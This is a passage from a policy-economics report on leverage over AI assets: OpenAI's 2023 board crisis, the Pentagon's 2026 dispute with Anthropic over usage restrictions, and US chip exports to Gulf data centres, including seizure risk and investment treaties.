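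This protection weakens once either side has used it. In September 2025 Nexperia's Chinese managers still depended mainly on European wafers. A year later they had a partial replacement, so the next threat to stop deliveries will frighten them less. The protection also works in both directions, because Nexperia's European factories needed Dongguan's packaging just as Dongguan needed their wafers. Both governments backed down. China began allowing exports again in November 2025, and the Dutch government then suspended its order.

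An AI project could be divided either way. If the contributors hand over the model weights with the chips, the host is in Wu's position and can keep using what it has until it needs something newer. If the weights stay on the contributors' servers abroad, and the chips in the host's data centre only handle requests those servers pass on, a cut-off by the contributors would stop the service the same day. The host could stop it just as quickly by switching off the electricity.

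## OpenAI's board crisis of 2023 and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

Allen Wu ran Arm China for almost two years after its board dismissed him, because he held the company's seal and the business could keep running on designs it already had. OpenAI's directors had undisputed legal control when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but they agreed to reinstate him five days later. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had far more power than a company board when it tried to set terms for Anthropic, another AI developer, in early 2026. By that autumn the department had stopped using Anthropic's models, and Anthropic had kept the disputed restrictions.

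### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company that sold its products. Investors could receive a limited share of the profits but had no vote. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board. Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

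| Day | Events |
|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | The board dismisses Altman, saying he was "not consistently candid" with it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, becomes interim chief executive. Greg Brockman loses the chairmanship and resigns |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors press for Altman's return |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks fail, and the board appoints Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hires Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team |
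| Monday 20 November | Staff threaten to follow them. Sutskever signs the letter |
| Tuesday 21 November | Late in the evening, OpenAI announces that Altman will return under a new board |

OpenAI employees signed a letter telling the directors to resign and reinstate Altman. Tech Monitor (2023) gave an early count of 505 signatures from about 700 employees, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770, or 97 per cent, had signed by the end of Monday. According to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, the letter also said that Microsoft had promised a position to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, then said publicly that the company would match their pay. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) describes Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce also courting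 them.

OpenAI's employees could legally have moved to Microsoft and rebuilt OpenAI's models there. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law would have made it risky for most employers to let them rebuild the models, but Microsoft had a licence to OpenAI's technology.

The settlement was a compromise. D'Angelo stayed on the board, while Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Bret Taylor became chairman. Staff had asked for him, according to Mobile World Live's *OpenAI staff threaten mass exodus*. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

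### What the directors would have kept

If the staff had left, the board would still have controlled GPT-4's weights, the code and data behind it, the OpenAI name and a product with about 100 million weekly users, but it would have had only 23 employees to run them. In the earlier model of seizure, f, the seizer's productivity, would have been close to zero. ChatGPT needed engineers every day to keep it running, so losses would have started within hours, long before GPT-4 fell behind newer models.

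OpenAI's valuation suggests that investors were paying mostly for products its staff had not yet made. A share sale being prepared at the time valued the company at about $86 billion. Its revenue was running at about $1.3 billion a year, according to figures reported that October. Two years of revenue at that rate, before costs, would have come to $2.6 billion, or 3 per cent of the valuation. Bloomberg reported that weekend that some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, though partly to put pressure on the board.

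The directors looked for replacements. They asked Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and had earlier led research at OpenAI, about becoming chief executive and merging the two companies, but he declined. Few other teams could have taken over GPT-4 and trained its successor.

The nonprofit's purpose was to make sure that advanced AI benefited humanity, so the board had more than money to consider. The staff letter claimed the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be "consistent with the mission". A board that thought OpenAI was moving dangerously fast might have accepted losing the staff to slow it down. Microsoft's offer to hire them removed most of that option, because the same people would have continued the same work at a company the directors did not control.

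### Microsoft's instalments and its licence

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, reportedly added about $2 billion in 2021, and announced a larger commitment in January 2023 that the press put at $10 billion. The day after Altman's dismissal, Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of the $10 billion, and that much of it took the form of computing on Microsoft's servers, released in stages. As of September 2025, Microsoft had paid $11.6 billion of its total commitment of $13 billion, according to its accounts.

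Paying in stages gave Microsoft the kind of leverage the chemical companies got by building plants in instalments. Microsoft also supplied the computers that OpenAI used to train its models and run ChatGPT, and its contract made it the only cloud provider, so the directors could not have moved the work elsewhere quickly. There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off the computing, and it may have had no contractual right to, but the board would have had to bargain with it over every later payment.

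Microsoft also had the right to use what OpenAI had already made. Nadella said in an interview during the crisis that Microsoft would have all the rights it needed to continue if OpenAI disappeared. He wanted to reassure customers, and the contract was secret, but OpenAI's description of its structure confirmed that Microsoft had a licence. The licence covered technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board had the sole right to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

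OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and the two companies signed a new agreement.

| | In 2023 | Agreement of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models and products | Until AGI | Until 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Licence to confidential research methods | Terms not public | Until 2030, or until experts confirm AGI if that comes first |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI announces it, and an independent panel must confirm it |
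| Cloud computing | Microsoft is the only provider | OpenAI may buy elsewhere but commits to $250 billion of Microsoft's services |
| Microsoft's stake | Limited share of profits, no vote | About 27% of the company |

The nonprofit still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. It can no longer end Microsoft's licence by declaring AGI, so a future board that took the company in a new direction would find it harder to keep the technology from Microsoft. But the licence gives Microsoft new technology only while OpenAI has staff to develop it. If the staff left for a third company, both the nonprofit and Microsoft would be left with ageing models.

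### Money and silence

The value of the staff may not have been the only reason Altman returned. Most employees also had a financial interest in his return, because his dismissal put in doubt a planned sale that would have let them cash in their shares at the $86 billion valuation. The sale went ahead after he came back. This helps to explain why so many signed, and staff with no shares to sell might have been less united. It doesn't explain why the board gave way, since a board can ignore unhappy shareholders more easily than the loss of nearly everyone who runs the business.

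The employees' threat to leave for Microsoft may also have been partly a bluff. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that they had little wish to work there and that some had felt pressure to sign. The threat was never tested, so it is unclear how many would have left. But losing even half the staff in a week would have been disastrous for the directors.

The board's silence probably hurt it more. It never gave an example of Altman's lack of candour during the crisis, and Shear, its own appointee, reportedly asked for its reasons in writing. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter and had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to undermine them. Sutskever testified in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing. A law firm that later reviewed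 the affair found that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or finances.

If OpenAI's board had explained its decision on the Friday it fired Sam Altman, it might have kept some of the staff, perhaps enough to negotiate a different chief executive. Its silence therefore partly explains why 97 per cent of employees threatened to leave. But the directors would still have needed several hundred people to stay, and in five days they persuaded almost nobody.

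### What the Pentagon demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company later supplied special versions, called Claude Gov, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best account of what followed, drawing on both sides' emails and sworn statements. In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to a new internal platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use the models "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every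 AI contract include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of the other restrictions but kept the two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department change suppliers.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with the department. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions. The court noted that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied it was essential to it. This account of the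 meeting comes from Anthropic's head of policy, but the government did not dispute it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the department six months to phase them out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. Hegseth also forbade any company that did business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on 3 March, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

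### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | 26 March: suspended the measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
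| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the full court |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no chance to respond, and had no legal authority to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) quotes her saying in March that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude". Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the August ruling.

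The Washington court read the other law more broadly. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as "manipulating" the product, which the law treats as a risk whatever the motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

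The request for a rehearing was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the department may bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it, but it cannot stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. The designation does not bind other agencies. The department told the BBC in early October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

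The government's arguments changed during the case. In March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, warned that the company might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. Anthropic then gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access a model once the department had installed it. A week after his first statement, Michael wrote only about the risk in future versions, and by the summer the government's lawyers were saying that immediate access was not the department's "true concern". The department feared that Anthropic would train its wishes into the next Claude. This resembles the claim that a contributor's power lies in what it has yet to supply, but the department treated that power as a reason to leave Anthropic.

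### Delivering a model and training a new one

The government never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court has decided what the Act could have required. The Act lets the president make a company accept defence orders and fill them before its other orders. The regulations for these orders let a supplier refuse if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a product it does not supply. Courts have seldom had to interpret these exceptions, and never for AI models.

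An order for Claude Gov as Anthropic already sold it would have fitted the Act best, because Anthropic had delivered the product before and could copy it at almost no cost. An order for the same model without the two restrictions is harder to classify. The restrictions existed only in the contract and Anthropic could not enforce them technically, so removing them would have required no engineering. But Anthropic could have argued that they were part of its regular terms of sale, and the government could have replied that the Act overrides terms that limit national defence.

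Forcing Anthropic to train a new model, for example one that never refused a military request, would have been much harder. Anthropic did not supply such a model, and it could also have argued that the Constitution's protection of free speech bars the government from making it train a model that expresses judgements it rejects, although no court has settled whether training a model counts as speech. Anyone who wilfully disobeys an order under the Act can be fined up to $10,000 and imprisoned for up to a year. The Act does not stop engineers from resigning, and a law that did would be very hard to defend under the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude.

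The order would have been hard to enforce even if it was legal. A judge can establish whether a company has handed over a file, but not whether its researchers are doing their best. The buyer might discover poor work only after months of use, and would need people as skilled as the researchers it distrusted to find it. Another American law allows the president to take possession of the plant of a company that refuses a compulsory defence order, but Anthropic's plant consists largely of offices and rented computers.

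The government could also get newer models by placing a new order for each one as it comes out, as long as Anthropic keeps making them for its other customers. The company could escape only by ending all sales or leaving the country. A foreign government that seizes a data centre has no such power over developers abroad, so ageing models protect a developer much less against its own government than against a foreign one.

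Even this method would leave gaps, because a general version may refuse work that a government version accepts. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners had to change the arrangement before the agency could do its work. Under a compulsory order, the department would have needed the same help from people with less reason to give it.

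### How long the February model would have served

The models the department already had would not have stopped working. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an installed Claude model does not change or degrade on its own, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software but has to train a complete replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving it.

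For some purposes, a model from February, whether ordered or already installed, quickly became obsolete. On 7 April, 39 days after Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model first offered for defending computer systems. The court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the department that had just blacklisted Anthropic, began deploying it, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies do the same.

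Suppose the AI model's usefulness in hacking or defending networks halves every four months as opponents get better models. Four months is a guess, within the range of two to nine months that frontier models have kept their lead. In the model of seizure, a patient department with a working copy would then value it at about five and a half months of its present usefulness. If the department used the copy only to search and summarise documents, where its usefulness hardly declines, it would be worth ten years of present use, or two years to a department that discounts at 50 per cent.

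A war shortens the period over which a government needs a model to stay useful. The United States began its war with Iran the day after the deadline, and in April the appeals court cited the continuing conflict as a reason for refusing to suspend the designation. For a campaign of weeks or months, the existing model would have been nearly as good as later ones. The six-month phase-out is some evidence of this, since the department wanted to stop working with Anthropic but did not want to lose Claude that spring.

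### The power of staff and compute suppliers

OpenAI's staff could defeat their board because they could leave together for a company with computers and a licence to the technology. If they had resigned with nowhere to go, they would have had to raise money, find thousands of scarce chips and avoid a lawsuit over trade secrets, and the directors could have waited for some of them to come back. Without the staff, Microsoft could have run GPT-4 for its own customers but would have had to find other people to build the next model. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reports that Microsoft signalled it would not oppose Altman's return to OpenAI, which suggests that it cared more about who did the work than about which company employed them.

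Anthropic's staff sided with its management against the department. The company refused to change its terms, but it could not make the department accept them, because others would supply similar models. Hegseth had said as much in the February meeting, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. Some OpenAI and Google employees supported Anthropic in court in their personal capacities, but their employers went on dealing with the department. If those employees had threatened to leave, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, the department's other suppliers would have looked less secure.

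Compute suppliers could have been Anthropic's weak point. The company trains and runs its models largely on computers owned by Amazon and Google, which both sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" would have forced them to choose between the department and Anthropic. Without their computers, Anthropic would have kept its staff and weights but had no way to train another large model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said in March that they would keep offering Claude to customers other than the department. Amazon and Google are also large investors in Anthropic, so fully obeying the ban would have damaged their own investments.

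The first court order against the ban came 27 days after Hegseth announced it. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Anthropic's staff and newer models gave the government a reason to keep talking to the company, but only the court stopped the government from cutting Anthropic off from suppliers and customers. OpenAI's employees did not need a court's protection in 2023 because their board had no power over Microsoft, which was offering to hire them.

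## AI data centres in the Gulf

A Gulf government that wanted newer chips or models could not threaten an American supplier with a compulsory order, as Washington threatened Anthropic. It could only take what was already on its territory. Since May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have been preparing to host large AI data centres.

### The plans of 2025

President Trump toured the Gulf that month, just after his administration announced it would scrap the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era measure that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The largest deal of the tour was a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, led by G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls. Just Security estimated that the campus could eventually hold 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, while the largest AI cluster in the world at the time had 200,000 chips.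 The first part of the campus, Stargate UAE, is a joint project of G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

The United States would reportedly let the UAE buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies with data centres on the campus would get the rest. Saudi Arabia was to have about 1 gigawatt of AI computing, starting with an order of 18,000 chips. Humain, its national AI company, spoke of 600,000 chips over three years.

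At 500,000 chips a year, the Abu Dhabi campus would take five years to fill. If the owners replaced each chip after five years, they would need 500,000 new ones every year for as long as the campus ran.

### What the host could take

In 2025 it was unclear who would own the chips on the campus. American companies might own theirs, or G42 might own the whole cluster and give American companies the exclusive right to rent their part. The table assumes that the American companies own their chips.

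| Part | Likely owner | What the Emirati government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings and power supply | G42 and other Emirati companies | Already controls them |
| G42's fifth of the chips | G42 | Already controls them |
| The other four-fifths | American cloud and AI companies | Block their removal and run them |
| Model weights | Developers such as OpenAI | Copy them, if the developer keeps a usable copy on site |
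| Engineers | | Hire those who are willing to stay |

If G42 owned all the chips, the government could take only the right to use them from the tenants. Losing a lease would hurt an American company much less than losing its hardware, though it might also lose any rent paid in advance.

Bank of Italy researchers estimate that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips costs $4.5 million, a third of it for the site. On that estimate, the servers for a full campus would cost about $104 billion. If the American companies do own their chips, their four-fifths share would cost about $83 billion. If chips lose 35 per cent of their value a year, that share would be worth about $47 billion when the fifth yearly delivery arrived.

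Developers decide for themselves whether to keep weights in the Gulf. The Diffusion Rule would have required export licences for the most advanced weights, but the Commerce Department formally removed that control in November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a note by the law firm Holland & Knight.

### Yearly deliveries as a check

If chips arrive in yearly batches, each with American permission, the host state should be less likely to seize them. Commentators recognised this in 2025, though an article in Just Security still warned that the Gulf states could "even try to seize control of the chips". Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* was more confident, arguing that only the United States could supply advanced chips in quantity, so Washington could make continued access conditional on concessions, such as limits on Gulf investment in Chinese AI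 companies.

The check depends on how fast the host's stock of chips loses value. At 35 per cent a year, the chips on the campus would never be worth more than about 3.4 years of new deliveries, however long deliveries continued. At 10 per cent a year, the rate for a host cut off from new chips, the stock would be worth 4.1 years of deliveries after five annual deliveries, and would keep rising with each further one.

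The rent that the American companies pay also matters. Suppose G42 earns only a normal return on the site. The site makes up a third of the cost and has to bring in about 16 per cent of its value a year, with 10 per cent as a return and 6 per cent to cover ageing. The servers make up the other two-thirds and have to bring in 45 per cent of their value a year. The rent would then be about 15 per cent of the data centre's yield, slightly less than the 18 per cent that a patient host needs in the earlier model of seizure.

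That model assumes that the host runs the equipment at 80 per cent of the contributors' productivity, which is probably too high for the UAE. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the country's AI specialists were educated there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70 per cent in the United States. Many of the UAE's specialists could leave after a seizure. At 50 per cent productivity, the host would need only 11 per cent of the yield, so ordinary rent would be enough to discourage seizure. The government also has a strong interest in keeping what it gets from the United States, above all weapons and military protection.

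### Few chips by mid-2026

For more than a year the supplier used its leverage, and the host had little of its own. After the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule, older rules still required US government approval for every chip sale to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of 35,000 Blackwell processors to G42 and Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year, but by July 2026 it had received only a "first batch" of unknown size. Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025.

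According to Just Security, the Commerce Department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges, and attached security and reporting conditions. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a commitment to match chip access with investment in American AI infrastructure.

Only some of this was hold-up, because asking a partner to keep a promise is not demanding better terms, and some of the delay came from disagreements within the American government about G42's reported ties to the Chinese company Huawei. The UAE was still exposed to hold-up because it had to spend money on the site before it could be sure of getting the chips. Based on the Bank of Italy figures, halls and power for 100,000 Blackwell chips would cost about $2.1 billion, and each year without the chips would cost about $210 million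 in interest at 10 per cent.

The licences also depended on who held office in Washington. The November approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. There is no proof that the purchase influenced the approvals, but a later administration might view them less favourably.

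### The rule of July 2026

In July 2026 the American government gave up part of its control over Emirati chip supplies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which oversees export controls, removed the UAE from two lists of countries of concern, one for chemical and biological weapons and one for missiles. It added the UAE to Country Group A:5, which includes some of America's closest allies. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), took effect on 10 July and was published four days later. BIS gave the UAE's help in the American war against Iran as one of its reasons.

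The US still generally requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE, but BIS exempted a list of named buyers. *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, says that press reports of licence-free trade overstated the change. Just Security, by contrast, wrote that the change gave the UAE and G42 "near-unfettered access" to American AI technology.

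| Buyer in the UAE | Position since July 2026 | How it could end |
|---|---|---|
| Ministries and armed forces | No licence needed, no end date | A new American rule |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 | Lapses unless they become American companies or win new approval |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed, no end date | A new American rule |
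| MGX, an Emirati investment company | Licence needed, with a promise of favourable review | Refusal of a licence |
| Everyone else | Licence needed, or a request to join the list | Refusal |

The exemption for ministries does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), companies apply to BIS to join the list, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser.

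Most of the campus's expected chips would go to buyers on the list, so the yearly check is weaker than it was. Under the licences, shipments needed official approval, but those to the eight American companies and Emirati ministries now go ahead unless officials stop them. G42 and Core42 will be cut off in April unless officials act. Even if they were cut off, the Emirati armed forces could still import chips, which seems odd if the deadline is meant to keep a hold over the host.

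The gap between Saudi Arabia and the UAE has also widened, because the Saudi company Humain still needs licences. Just Security doubted that Washington could keep favouring one country over the other.

### How quickly Washington could tighten the rules

American law lets BIS change export rules without public notice, a comment period or a delay. The July rule took effect on the day officials filed it for publication. BIS can impose controls quickly as well as remove them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS filed a rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026 and that the rule took effect three days later. Some shipments already on their way had 30 days' grace.

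The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries where advanced chips need a licence, with an exception for many American buyers. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The UAE kept its favourable treatment, under which listed buyers need no licence and officials will presume that other buyers' applications should be approved, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

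A second part of the rule applies everywhere, including to listed Emirati buyers. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to any data centre that gives companies from China, or from other countries under an American arms embargo, more than 12 million units of total processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, a tiny part of a large campus. Before the July rule, BIS limited Chinese access to Emirati data centres through conditions in the export licences. The July rule weakened that limit, and this part of the new rule restores it.

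The limit can also apply to chips that a data centre already has. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an owner needs permission if it later begins to sell that much computing to Chinese customers. BIS cannot switch off a chip in Abu Dhabi, so the penalty is mostly the loss of future chips. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat works only on an owner that wants more American chips, so it would not work on a host that had seized the existing ones and given up on getting more.

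The legal process is therefore fast enough for the United States to withhold the next yearly batch of chips, but politics may delay the decision. The American military needs its bases in the UAE, the UAE has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and American chip and cloud companies want the business. The UAE won its place on the favoured list partly by being useful in a war. An administration that needed the UAE's help again might hesitate to cut off its chips, even after a dispute over American property.

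### G42's deadline

The April 2027 deadline for G42 comes from a short clause in the July rule. In EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), American export-control experts said they had never seen anything like the clause. They did not know whether G42 could satisfy it by registering in an American state or would have to sell a majority of its shares to Americans. Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become mostly American-owned, and Bloomberg reported in September that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake. G42 says that it already has American shareholders and will comply with all applicable requirements.

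Chile and the Andean Pact sought majority stakes in foreign-owned businesses. Here the supplier's government may obtain a majority of the host's own company, G42, in return for chips that G42 cannot get elsewhere. EnterpriseAM notes that Emirati leaders would lose more than money, because they want to show that a Gulf country can be a major AI power independent of the United States and China. G42 can also apply for new approval by the deadline, so its owners may never have to choose between keeping control and getting the chips.

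A sale would also create a risk of seizure that does not exist now. The Emirati government has no reason to seize chips from a company that its national security adviser controls. If Americans owned most of G42, its chips would be foreign property in the UAE, and the government's share of their earnings would fall.

### Iranian strikes

In 2026, Iran damaged data centres in the Gulf that it was not trying to seize. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones and missiles hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a video threatening the Stargate campus. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain again. By then, according to Just Security, Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

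Fast chip depreciation does not deter this kind of loss. Iran wanted to put pressure on Washington through US partners in the Gulf, so it did not need spare parts, newer models or the owners' goodwill afterwards. Withholding the next delivery would punish the UAE, which was the victim, rather than Iran.

The war also weakened the Gulf's main commercial attraction, which was speed. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre took about 22 months in the UAE and about two years in the United States. An analysis in Just Security found that returns in the UAE would probably fall below those in the United States if war added six months to construction and 10 per cent to the cost of everything except the computing equipment, and if insurance cost 0.5 per cent of the investment each year.

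They call these assumptions relatively conservative, and the insurance cost does look low. A premium of 0.5 per cent would cover one total loss in 200 years, but Amazon's sites in Bahrain came under attack at least twice in five months. Delay is still the larger cost. For one Blackwell rack, the premium is about $22,500 a year, while a six-month delay would postpone about $3 million of income at late-November rents. Satellite images suggest that work on the Stargate campus continued despite the fighting.

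War also makes seizure more tempting. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that an attack ends the project, whoever is running it, the host has less reason to wait for future income, and the share of the yield that a patient host needs rises from 18 to 29 per cent. A government under attack might also want the computing for its own defence. The UAE has shown no sign of wanting to seize a project for either reason. It depends on the United States for defence, so this war has given it a stronger reason to keep its American partners content.

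### Chinese chips, foreign stakes and old chips

A host that seized American chips would need another supplier, and China is the only candidate. Just Security cited reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 Ascend 910B chips for Huawei in 2024 and would make about 300,000 in 2025, plus 100,000 of the newer 910C. On published speeds, roughly seven 910Bs or three 910Cs match one B200. Huawei's projected output for 2025 would therefore have equalled about 76,000 B200s, or 15 per cent of the UAE's yearly quota. The first Huawei deployment outside China, which Malaysia announced in May 2025, involved 3,000 chips.

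Huawei's output has probably risen since. But Chinese buyers were paying two and a half to four times the American price for smuggled Nvidia servers in late 2026, which suggests that Chinese chips were still not meeting demand at home. If China sent the UAE enough chips to replace 15 per cent of what it lost, and let it keep half the yield from them, the patient host's threshold would rise only from 18 to about 24 per cent. Huawei alone is therefore a weak rival supplier for a campus of this size.

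Chinese technology could be a good enough alternative for smaller projects. Lawfare reports that TAMM, a government services platform in the UAE, runs on Tencent's cloud, and that Huawei Cloud is helping the Saudi government build a data platform. A government that wanted AI only for its own administration would need far fewer chips than one that sold computing to the world. The Gulf states have also kept their links to Chinese AI companies. Aramco's venture arm joined a $400 million investment in the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024. G42 sold its stakes in companies such as ByteDance that year, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. But the stakes went to another fund overseen by the UAE's national security adviser, who also oversees G42.

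Gulf investors have also been buying into AI elsewhere. MGX is backing a data centre near Paris with the French developer Mistral, Aramco has invested in the French quantum-computing company Pasqal, and Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund is putting money into data infrastructure abroad. These stakes, particularly those in France, give the Gulf states some access to AI that does not depend on Washington. But foreign governments can freeze assets held abroad. BIS puts Emirati investment in the United States at over $1 trillion. Freezing a twentieth of it would cost the UAE about as much as the American companies' chips on a full campus would be worth. The threat of such a freeze may protect American owners better than the depreciation of their chips does.

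Renting out seized chips would be the easiest way to earn from them while old chips were scarce. If the host rented out 400,000 B200s, one year's American allocation, at half the late-November price, it would take in about $17 billion a year before costs. Most American and European customers would refuse to rent stolen hardware, but Chinese companies might accept it. The November rule has closed many of the foreign data centres they relied on. This has raised what they would pay a host that ignored American law, and so made seizure more profitable.

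The UAE would have to find ways to collect the money, because American sanctions could target its customers as well as the UAE itself. It would also be giving up its place as a hub for American companies in return for a few years of high rents. With Chinese chips too scarce to replace American ones, that looks like a bad trade as long as the UAE's leaders expect the campus to keep growing.

### What investment treaties offer

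Many countries have signed investment treaties, which let a foreign company claim compensation from the host government before an international tribunal. These treaties usually allow a government to take foreign property only for a public purpose, without discrimination and in return for prompt payment of its market value. Chips and buildings clearly count as property. Most treaties also cover intellectual property, which should include model weights, though no tribunal seems to have decided a case about weights.

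The United States has had an investment treaty with Bahrain since 2001 but has long had none with the UAE or Saudi Arabia, which leaves a gap in American owners' protection. A company can sometimes get round this by holding its data centre through a subsidiary in a country that has a treaty with the host state, such as Britain, whose treaty with the UAE has been in force since 1993. ExxonMobil used this approach in Venezuela, moving its projects under a Dutch holding company in 2005 and 2006. The tribunal let it claim under the Dutch treaty, but only for disputes that arose after the move, so an owner has to arrange its protection before a dispute arises.

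The amount of compensation would be hard to settle. Tribunals normally award an asset's value just before the seizure, so the owner does not lose out if the asset ages during the case. But early in 2026 about two months of rent on an A100 chip equalled its resale price, so a tribunal that counted the rent would award far more than one that used the resale price. Awards also take years, and ExxonMobil got its first one seven years after it lost its project. A patient host government would value a payment that far off at about half its size, and an impatient government would value it at 3 per cent of its size.

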